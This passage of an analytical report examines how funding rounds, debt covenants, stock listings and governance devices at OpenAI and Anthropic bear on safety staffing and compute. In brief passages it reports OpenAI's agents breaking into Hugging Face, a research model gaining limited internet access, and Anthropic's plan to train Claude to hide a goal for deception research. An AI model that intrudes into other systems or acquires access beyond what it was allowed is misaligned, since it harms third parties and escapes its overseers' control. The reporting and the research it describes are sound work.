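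The later payments are larger, with about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). The table below compares that sum with the $237 billion and with revenue from October 2026 through the end of 2030. The middle row is based on revenue staying at its level in the third quarter of 2026, and the other two on revenue immediately halving or doubling.

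| Yearly revenue | Revenue to end of 2030 | Revenue plus $237 billion | Left after commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33.9 billion | $144 billion | $381 billion | −$66 billion |
| $67.8 billion | $288 billion | $526 billion | $78 billion |
| $135.7 billion | $577 billion | $814 billion | $366 billion |

The money in the last column has to cover salaries and all other costs. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that rate, they would take $55 billion of the $78 billion in the middle row. The remaining $23 billion is about $5.4 billion a year, or roughly $1 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, for pay and everything else. Anthropic could therefore just about meet its commitments with no growth, but it would have little room to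 hire. If revenue halved, it would have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate even before paying salaries.

Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly, because about 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for Claude by usage. But the commitments currently resemble the case where debt overhang does little harm, since Anthropic has far more cash than it owes in the near future. For now, they mainly give the company a strong reason to keep growing.

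Dismissing safety staff would also save very little. If each of the 119 people in Glass.ai's count cost $2 million a year (again an invented figure), the total would be $238 million, or about 0.3% of the $70.7 billion. Managers who needed money would gain more by using safety researchers' compute to serve customers.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety research, the share Anthropic measured for one week in July, the cost was about $360 million. In the same six months, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. The safety researchers' compute might therefore have supported up to $2.4 billion of sales, if enough customers had wanted it at the same prices. This figure is very uncertain, partly because internal use includes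 things other than research. Capability researchers also use compute that could serve customers, but their use is easier to defend because their work is expected to improve later products.

Outsiders can't repeat these calculations for OpenAI because it has filed only confidential paperwork for a listing, so it has no public schedule of payments. The $100 billion it added to its Amazon contract averages $12.5 billion a year over eight years, but Amazon is only one of several suppliers. The $500 billion total for Stargate, its data-centre plan, doesn't show how much OpenAI itself will pay, because it expects to share the cost with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. OpenAI's undrawn credit line had grown to more than $5 billion by the summer of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic may expand credit line beyond $10 billion*.

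### Loans, bonds and credit ratings

Banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed in September 2026 to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion over five years. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) describes the main conditions. Anthropic had to provide guarantees and security, so the banks could claim certain assets if it didn't repay. It can end this arrangement by getting an investment-grade rating, which marks a fairly safe borrower, from two of the three main credit rating agencies. The interest rate also depends on the rating, and is half a percentage point higher at BBB−, the lowest investment grade, than at A. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, that difference would cost it $75 million a year.

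These conditions protect the banks' money and leave staffing to the company. There is no sign that Anthropic's lenders have required safety tests as a covenant, and they may not be able to. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some of the lenders Anthropic approached for a $4.6 billion deal in 2026 had not seen its finances in detail, and that some of them turned the deal down. Lenders who can't see a company's detailed finances are unlikely to gain influence over its research budget.

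Separate companies owe most of the debt that people call Anthropic's bonds. In each deal, a new company borrows money to buy Broadcom's chips, rents them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay the lenders. It must repay the senior debt first, and Broadcom guarantees that debt. The junior lenders depend on Anthropic paying its rent. In a $35 billion deal in June, the senior debt paid 5.75% interest and the junior debt 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. The junior debt in a $63 billion deal in October yields more than 10%.

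Kroll Bond Rating Agency, a smaller rating firm, rated the junior debt in both deals BB+, one notch below investment grade. The three main agencies had not yet rated Anthropic by late November, but bond investors expected them to give a similar rating. Many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy debt rated below investment grade, known as "junk". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the American junk bond market at about $1.7 trillion, compared with $8.6 trillion for investment-grade corporate bonds.

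A junk rating makes compute more expensive for Anthropic, because its rent has to be high enough to satisfy the lenders. One extra percentage point of interest on the $18 billion of junior debt in the October deal would come to $180 million a year. Managers who want a better rating have a reason to show steady profits, and safety researchers bring in little revenue. But an accident that stopped sales would also alarm lenders. An investment-grade portfolio manager quoted by The Business Times expected the rating agencies to look at Anthropic's future payments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers, none of which depends much on whether an extra hundred employees work on safety or on products.

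A default would be much more serious. Anthropic warned that if it missed certain payments or other obligations, a large part of its lease payments could fall due at once, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. A default would also limit its use of Broadcom's $42 billion loan, so it could lose credit just when it needed cash. This is the most likely way for a financing contract to cause sudden job cuts at Anthropic. Workplace safety declined after companies in older industries broke loan covenants, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, but Anthropic has more than $200 billion available and is a long way from default.

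### What the prospectus discloses about safety spending

Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and that it has to divide limited funds between compute, talent and safety. It described the returns on its safety spending as unclear and gave no figure for that spending (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reporting from a September draft).

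This is the most direct statement in the financing documents that safety competes with other spending, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic has cut safety work. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over an omission, and this statement would be true of any lab. "Limited funds" is also an odd description of a company with $131.8 billion in the bank, and compute and experienced researchers are probably scarcer than money. Anthropic argued elsewhere in the document that the market would reward reliable and secure AI systems. If it is right, that would mainly protect the safety work that customers notice.

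The effect of the listing is hard to follow without a figure for safety spending. Shareholders can read how much Anthropic spent on compute each quarter, but they can't see whether the safety budget grew with it. The company also doesn't disclose how it decides the split of compute between training, research and customers. Managers could reduce the safety share for several years without having to explain it to investors, or increase it without investors noticing the cost.

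### Pressure outside the contracts

Investors can influence a lab without any written right to do so, because it may need more of their money. Anthropic has said that it may have to seek further financing sooner than it expected. It can borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, but it would have to persuade investors or lenders to provide anything beyond that. An investor who thinks a lab is moving too slowly can refuse to take part in its next round, and managers who foresee this may try to please investors in advance. Because no contract records this pressure, outsiders would have to learn of it from people involved or infer it from a change in the lab's behaviour shortly before it raises money.

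Share prices are easier to observe. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, traders worried that labs would buy fewer chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that slower progress would not mean less investment, although enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped.

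This episode suggests that investors dislike the idea of a slowdown and that executives feel they need to reassure them. We can infer much less from it about safety staff, because a lab that hired 500 more safety researchers and kept buying chips at the same rate would have given those traders little to worry about. Anthropic also wasn't publicly traded at the time, so most of the losses fell on shareholders of other companies.

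Anthropic's shares closed at $81.90 on the Tuesday after the listing, below the offer price of $83. Investors were also worried about the company's spending commitments and credit rating, so the drop doesn't show what they thought about safety. A long fall in the price would matter more, because new shares would raise less money and staff, who also hold equity, would feel poorer.

Anthropic has sometimes put caution ahead of its commercial interests. Before the listing, it delayed the first training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the company would have to direct its talent "even more so than it has already" towards checking that its systems are safe. Unlike most statements to investors, this was a promise about staffing, but he gave no number or date.

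## Legal protections for a lab's mission

It would be hard to hold Amodei to that promise in court. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also written their missions into charters, special shares and agreements with state governments, some of which are legally binding. These documents mostly determine who chooses the directors and who can stop a release. None of the published ones sets a number of safety staff or a budget for safety research, so any effect on staffing depends on the people who hold these powers.

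### OpenAI's non-profit and profit cap

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, its non-profit kept control of the new for-profit business. A non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their legal duties to its charitable purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, usually only the directors themselves and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. A safety researcher who thought OpenAI employed too few safety staff could have complained to the attorney general, but normally could not have sued.

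OpenAI also limited investors' profits to at most 100 times their investment. Below that limit, the cap didn't change investors' incentives. If a new product team would raise profits from five to twenty times the investment, a capped investor would want that team as much as an uncapped one would.

A cap on returns could make investors more cautious as they approach it. In the earlier example, a certain $110 million and a bold plan with an even chance of $220 million or nothing are worth the same on average. With a cap of $150 million, the bold plan is worth only $75 million to investors, so they would prefer the certain $110 million. But Weiss points out that investors with little more to gain also have less reason to give up profit now for a more valuable company later, and strict safety standards may require that sacrifice. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, and nobody has published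 comparable staff counts from before and after.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring: California's, because its headquarters are there, and Delaware's, because that state's law governs it. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. Under the final agreements, the non-profit (now the OpenAI Foundation) can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee has formal powers over the company.

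The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI's non-profit describes the safety committee's powers. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models. A separate contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend board meetings and has access to the same information as the directors.

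The memorandum does not require the company to fund safety research, employ a minimum number of safety staff or reserve compute for them. The closest provision requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the employees and other resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could use this provision to give the committee, say, twenty full-time researchers. But the provision covers support for the foundation's own work, so using it to double the company's safety teams would be hard to justify.

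Another clause requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose they can spend $400 million a year on either 200 safety researchers or a new product. If this choice counts as a safety issue, they may not consider the profit they would lose by funding the researchers. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Even under a broad definition, directors could choose the product if they sincerely believed it would do more than the researchers for OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

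The committee could also require extra staff before a release, for example by refusing to approve a model until thirty more people had tested it. That would help with checks on finished models more than with research that takes years.

Only the attorney general and the non-profit are parties to the memorandum, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes between them. Neither can end it alone, but they could agree to weaken it. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure was making a stock market listing difficult. Delaware's conditions are similar. They include advance notice of significant governance changes and at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

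Outsiders disagreed about how effective these terms were. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, LAist reported. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

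The committee has since shown that it can slow a release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested model delays and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. However, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from an internal group.

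The committee seems to have few people of its own. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the non-profit had no staff for AI safety research and called it a "grantmaking organization". Kolter was the only foundation director not on the company's board until that September, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, became the second. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

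### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider its shareholders, the people it affects, and its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets them hire more safety researchers at the expense of profit, but does not oblige them to. People harmed when directors balance these interests badly have no right to sue over it, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Shareholders can sue, but courts rarely overrule directors who acted carefully and without a conflict of interest. Weiss considers the legal form nearly unnecessary even for protecting directors who spend on safety, since directors of an ordinary company can already defend that spending as good for its long-term value.

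The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust holds one special share, which it can use to elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Its lawyers write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it has a right to advance notice of certain major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The trust might use such a veto to stop a large cut to the safety team, but could not use it to create new posts.

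Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties. Anthropic's trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its lawyers gave the right to sue to the company and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this arrangement curious. Shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but would have little reason to sue those who let it make money unsafely. If the trustees ignored a shrinking safety team, probably nobody with the right to sue would want to do so.

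The seven founders hold their 50.1% of the vote through another special share, which also lets them choose the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

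Critics have long worried that shareholders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule it under terms that had not been published, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end it. Since the listing, according to NPR, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' 50.1% counts in that vote, they can dissolve the trust on their own. thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust together with employees, who hold a class of shares that votes only on special matters. In either case, outside investors cannot end the trust without the founders, and any one founder can block its dissolution.

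### If the trust wanted more safety staff

Suppose the trustees decide Anthropic needs 200 more safety researchers and the founders refuse. The trustees cannot hire anyone or change the budget, so they would have to persuade the directors they elected. Those directors must use their own judgement, but the trust can replace any who disagree.

If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its appointees agree, they can outvote the other three and approve a budget that includes the posts. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October that one of the four seats was vacant, and that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. A three-to-three vote would then have left the decision to Amodei, one of the founders who had refused.

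The founders would still run the company after losing the vote, and they could recruit slowly or fill the new posts with people who already tested products. The board could dismiss an executive who ignored its budget, but this might provoke the kind of revolt by staff and investors that returned Altman to OpenAI within days in November 2023. Directors might reasonably decide that 200 researchers were not worth that risk and save the threat of dismissal for a dangerous release.

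The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors without first dissolving the trust, which one dissenting founder could prevent. If they succeeded and the four seats passed to a general shareholder vote, they would control the whole board. Dissolving the trust would be out of proportion to the dispute. At an assumed $2 million each, the researchers would cost $400 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The founders would more likely agree to some of the posts, and the public might never hear of the disagreement.

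The process would take fewer steps at OpenAI, because the foundation appoints every director of the company and could replace a board that refused to hire. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling their own decision.

### Why legal scholars doubt these protections

Weiss argues that formal control is often weaker than it looks. Whoever supplies a lab's money, compute or knowledge can pressure even the most public-spirited outsiders, who may give in rather than watch the lab fail. Outsiders may also lack competence. A trustee can see that the safety team is small, but a founder is probably better able to judge whether 200 more researchers would find anything useful.

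Weiss also warns that unusual structures may drive away the money and talent that responsible development needs. Anthropic's listing is evidence against this for at least one lab, since investors were willing to buy shares that gave them very little say. A less sought-after company might not get such terms.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about employees and suppliers with equity, and it also draws on research into companies owned by charitable foundations, which are more common in Europe. Separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help protect the mission. These companies also do better when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes them less likely to grow loyal to managers but also less likely to feel like owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little separation.

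Tallarita worries that the trust's formal power is fragile. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's control. Trustees who know that others can abolish the trust may avoid the fight, so the founders and employees might not have to act.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If Tallarita is right, Anthropic could strengthen its safety commitments by making the trust harder to dissolve. But the informal pressure Weiss describes would continue even if the trust were permanent. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* implies that a lab would have to change what its staff and suppliers stand to gain. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law put more weight on who the trustees are, telling Stokel-Walker that the choice of five people was "a gamble of sorts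 on the character of those individuals".

### Outside investors and the founders' own incentives

The labs' best argument for these structures is that safety research costs money every quarter but may not prevent an accident until years later, and executives can keep funding it if impatient shareholders cannot remove them. Anthropic's prospectus describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports a further warning that the company may delay or abandon commercial opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

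This argument is reasonable as far as outside investors are concerned, but founders who are safe from shareholders are also free to neglect safety. The devices differ in whom they restrain:

| Device | Limits on outside investors | Limits on executives or founders | Possible effect on safety staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (until 2025) | Weak, except near the cap | Weak, through caps on employees' returns | Indirect, through incentives |
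| OpenAI Foundation's power over the board | Strong | Partial, as Altman and most other directors sit on both boards | Can appoint directors who favour hiring |
| Safety and Security Committee | Strong on safety issues | Can halt a release | Can require staff as a condition of release |
| Public benefit duty | Lets directors resist pressure for profit | Very weak | Permits more hiring but does not require it |
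| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Strong | Partial, as all seven founders together could help to dissolve it | Can elect directors who favour hiring |
| Founders' 50.1% share | Strong | None | Depends on what the founders want |

The founders have a much stronger financial incentive to resist a long delay to an important model than to resist a larger safety team. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, according to figures in Financial Express, so a $1 fall in the share price costs them about $1.7 billion on paper. Since they own less than a tenth of the company, their portion of the $400 million a year for 200 more researchers would be under $40 million. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they would personally lose in either case. A lab could therefore hire many safety researchers and still be unwilling to delay a product.

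### Whether these protections have changed staffing

None of these devices is publicly known to have changed the number of safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, or the compute they received. The two delays that Kolter described are the clearest use of a legal power for safety, but they concerned releases. The non-profit board used its control to dismiss Altman in 2023, but Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Anthropic's trust has elected directors, but no published account shows that the trust or those directors changed a hiring plan.

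The staff estimates from March 2026 do not suggest a large effect either. Anthropic's estimated safety share was close to the average for four labs, two of which (Google DeepMind and xAI) have no comparable trust or controlling non-profit. However, the count was too rough to rank the labs.

These protections could also affect staffing without any public sign of it. Managers who expect the trust's directors to object to a small safety team may hire more people for it before the directors raise the issue. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, from which outsiders may learn a little more. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include specific figures for the money and staff it provides to the safety committee.

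## OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their large funding rounds

OpenAI and Anthropic each grew from a small research group into a company worth a trillion dollars or more. Although journalists followed both closely, nobody published yearly counts of their safety staff. But the dates of funding rounds, team closures and model delays are public, so readers can check whether cuts to safety work tended to follow new funding.

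### OpenAI's first investors and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft. Two years later, seven former employees founded Anthropic. They thought OpenAI had become too commercial. But in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders mainly felt that OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei.

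Microsoft's money may have caused some of these disagreements, but a dispute about whether Altman was trustworthy could also have split a lab funded by donations. OpenAI was also still cautious in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because people might use it to produce convincing fake text (Fortune, 2026).

The split also shows why studying one lab alone can be misleading. OpenAI lost researchers who cared about safety, but those researchers raised $124 million for Anthropic and hired more people for similar work. The total number of safety researchers at the two labs may well have risen.

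### The Superalignment pledge

In January 2023 Microsoft announced another investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. Less than six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

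The team needed compute more than most safety researchers do because it planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to expand that system's work. OpenAI could hardly have promised so much compute without an investor that supplied it. Defenders of commercial funding can therefore cite the pledge as an example of investment making a larger safety project possible.

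How many safety researchers the project added is less clear. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI also moved in people from other teams and advertised for more, so its safety staff probably grew, but counting all the founding members as new safety staff would overstate the growth.

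*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received the promised compute, according to about half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team got far less than 20%. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers usually refused. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

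One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was a fixed amount, and its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the lab bought more chips. Suppose the lab had secured 100 units a year by then and its total later grew to 300. The table shows three readings of the promise that the source considered possible.

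| Reading of the promise | Units for the team in an early year | Share of 100 units | Share of 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 5% in each of the four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1% or 2% at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept a weak version of its promise while giving the team a share close to the New Yorker's figure. But if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to close the team in the first. The refused requests are weaker evidence, because there are no public figures on how often other teams' requests were refused. Chips were probably scarce throughout the company, since ChatGPT had brought in a huge number of users after its launch in November 2022.

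### The board crisis and the end of Superalignment

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

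The non-profit's directors had full legal control throughout, but they couldn't run a lab without its staff or its main supplier of compute. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts something close to this when employees and suppliers hold equity. Many of the staff had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. But many probably also supported Altman or feared that the lab would collapse, and the letter they signed can't show how much each motive mattered.

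The review that blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust is hard to check. thezvi writes in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the New Yorker's history of the company, that the investigators looked mainly for possible crimes and released no report.

The crisis did harm the Superalignment team. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it even harder to get compute afterwards, though another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, never returned to work at OpenAI. He and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other teams.

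More safety researchers left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and about 16 remained in August 2024. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and had left in April, so his estimates may be off by several people. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. Kokotajlo thought people had given up one by one, which would mean the group shrank without managers cutting posts. Bernstein found a similar pattern of key inventors leaving companies after stock market listings.

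OpenAI's leaders also had a different idea of useful safety research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing, and they put less emphasis on theories about how to control much more powerful ones. Altman later said in an interview that his instincts differed from much of traditional thinking about AI safety, according to Tech Brew. He might therefore have closed Superalignment even without investors, although work on current models is also easier to justify to investors.

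OpenAI disbanded the team 16 months after Microsoft announced its investment and about five months before OpenAI's next large round. Personal conflict explains the timing better than funding does. Funding may still have contributed by helping OpenAI become a product company in which safety researchers had to compete with millions of customers for chips.

### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

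OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. Later that month it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and the other members moved to other teams in the company. Preparations for the investment might have influenced the closure, since it came so soon after the round, but a small advisory team can also close because its leader leaves.

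In the first few months after its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI added to its safety work. It announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists and said it would plan as though each new model could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). It also hired a new head of preparedness, who leads work on severe risks such as cyberattacks. These changes would barely affect a staff count because they involved an advisory group and one executive. They also have an obvious cause other than funding, since OpenAI's models were getting better at cyberattacks.

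OpenAI's next reorganisation came in July 2026, after it raised $122 billion in March and announced on 8 June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock listing. It put its safety teams under the same vice-president as research, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, decided to leave. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

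Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. There was a similar argument in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible benefits but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

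Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for putting hard-to-measure work in a separate job. This is a reason against the merger, because a vice-president responsible for both research and safety has to divide their attention between them. But a separate safety team may learn about a dangerous design only when the model is nearly finished. The merger could therefore give safety researchers more influence over early decisions but make them less independent.

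The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and added OpenAI's response that the team still existed and that the people responsible for cyber, biological and other risks all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects. Nobody seems to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff would probably not have shown the change. But OpenAI may no longer have a single group that studies all the catastrophic risks together.

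### The 2026 pauses and the delayed listing

In the same summer, OpenAI suspended some employees' access to a model on safety grounds. The model, which was trained for very long tasks, had failed in ways that the usual tests had missed, and OpenAI built new tests during the suspension, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A day after publishing that account, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

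According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped many other jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

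A pause in other work can change safety's share of compute without changing anyone's job. If a lab uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for everything else, and then stops half of the other work, safety's share rises from 6% to 11.3%. When the other work resumes, the share falls back to 6%. A researcher who measured OpenAI in August and again in November might find a sharp fall in the safety share even if the company had cut nothing from safety research.

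The August pause came less than five months after the largest private funding round in OpenAI's history. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is evidence against the idea that a lab with investors will always put speed ahead of safety. The money may have helped, because a lab with plenty of cash can afford to leave expensive chips idle for two weeks. But the break-in explains the timing much better than the funding does, and a donor-funded lab would probably also have stopped after its agents attacked another company.

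In a September interview, Altman said OpenAI was delaying its stock listing because it had a lot of work to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). But the company had already said in June that a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, although she left open an earlier date. She also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

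OpenAI was already likely to delay going public, and safety concerns may have made the delay more certain. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that some sceptics think the reasons were financial, since OpenAI faced high compute costs and strong competition for business customers. OpenAI still relied on investors despite the delay, and at the end of September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private ones, according to Raj (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*. Altman also said then that it would be "bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long to list.

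### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. It had about 40 staff when it announced its $580 million round in April 2022, and about 5,300 by September 2026. Even if all 40 had stayed, more than 99% of the 2026 workforce would have joined after that round.

The number of safety staff at Anthropic almost certainly rose. Even if all 40 people there in 2022 had worked on safety, the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai found in March 2026 would be about three times as many. But the safety share probably fell a long way. Those 119 people were between 3.0% and 3.8% of Anthropic's workforce, on the earlier estimates of its size in March 2026, so the share fell if more than one of the original 40 worked on safety. Even if Glass.ai missed four out of five safety staff, the share fell if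 it was more than about 20%, or eight people, in 2022.

Investment probably caused both changes, because Anthropic couldn't have employed so many people or trained such large models without it. But the fall in the share doesn't show that anyone took resources away from safety research, since a company with customers also needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff.

Some of Anthropic's safety research depended on having a capable model. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the alignment team's plan to train a version of Claude to hide a goal, then test whether standard training would remove the deception. The team could have used a small model, but the result might not have applied to the models people use. This supports the claim that commercial money can pay for safety research that donors would find too expensive.

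Growth may still have weakened Anthropic's culture. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it expanded. Their accounts don't show how many people changed jobs or whether safety teams lost any work. But the thousands of employees hired later may have joined for different reasons than the first 40, so a safety team could keep its members and still lose support from the rest of the company.

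### Changes to Anthropic's safety policy and roadmap

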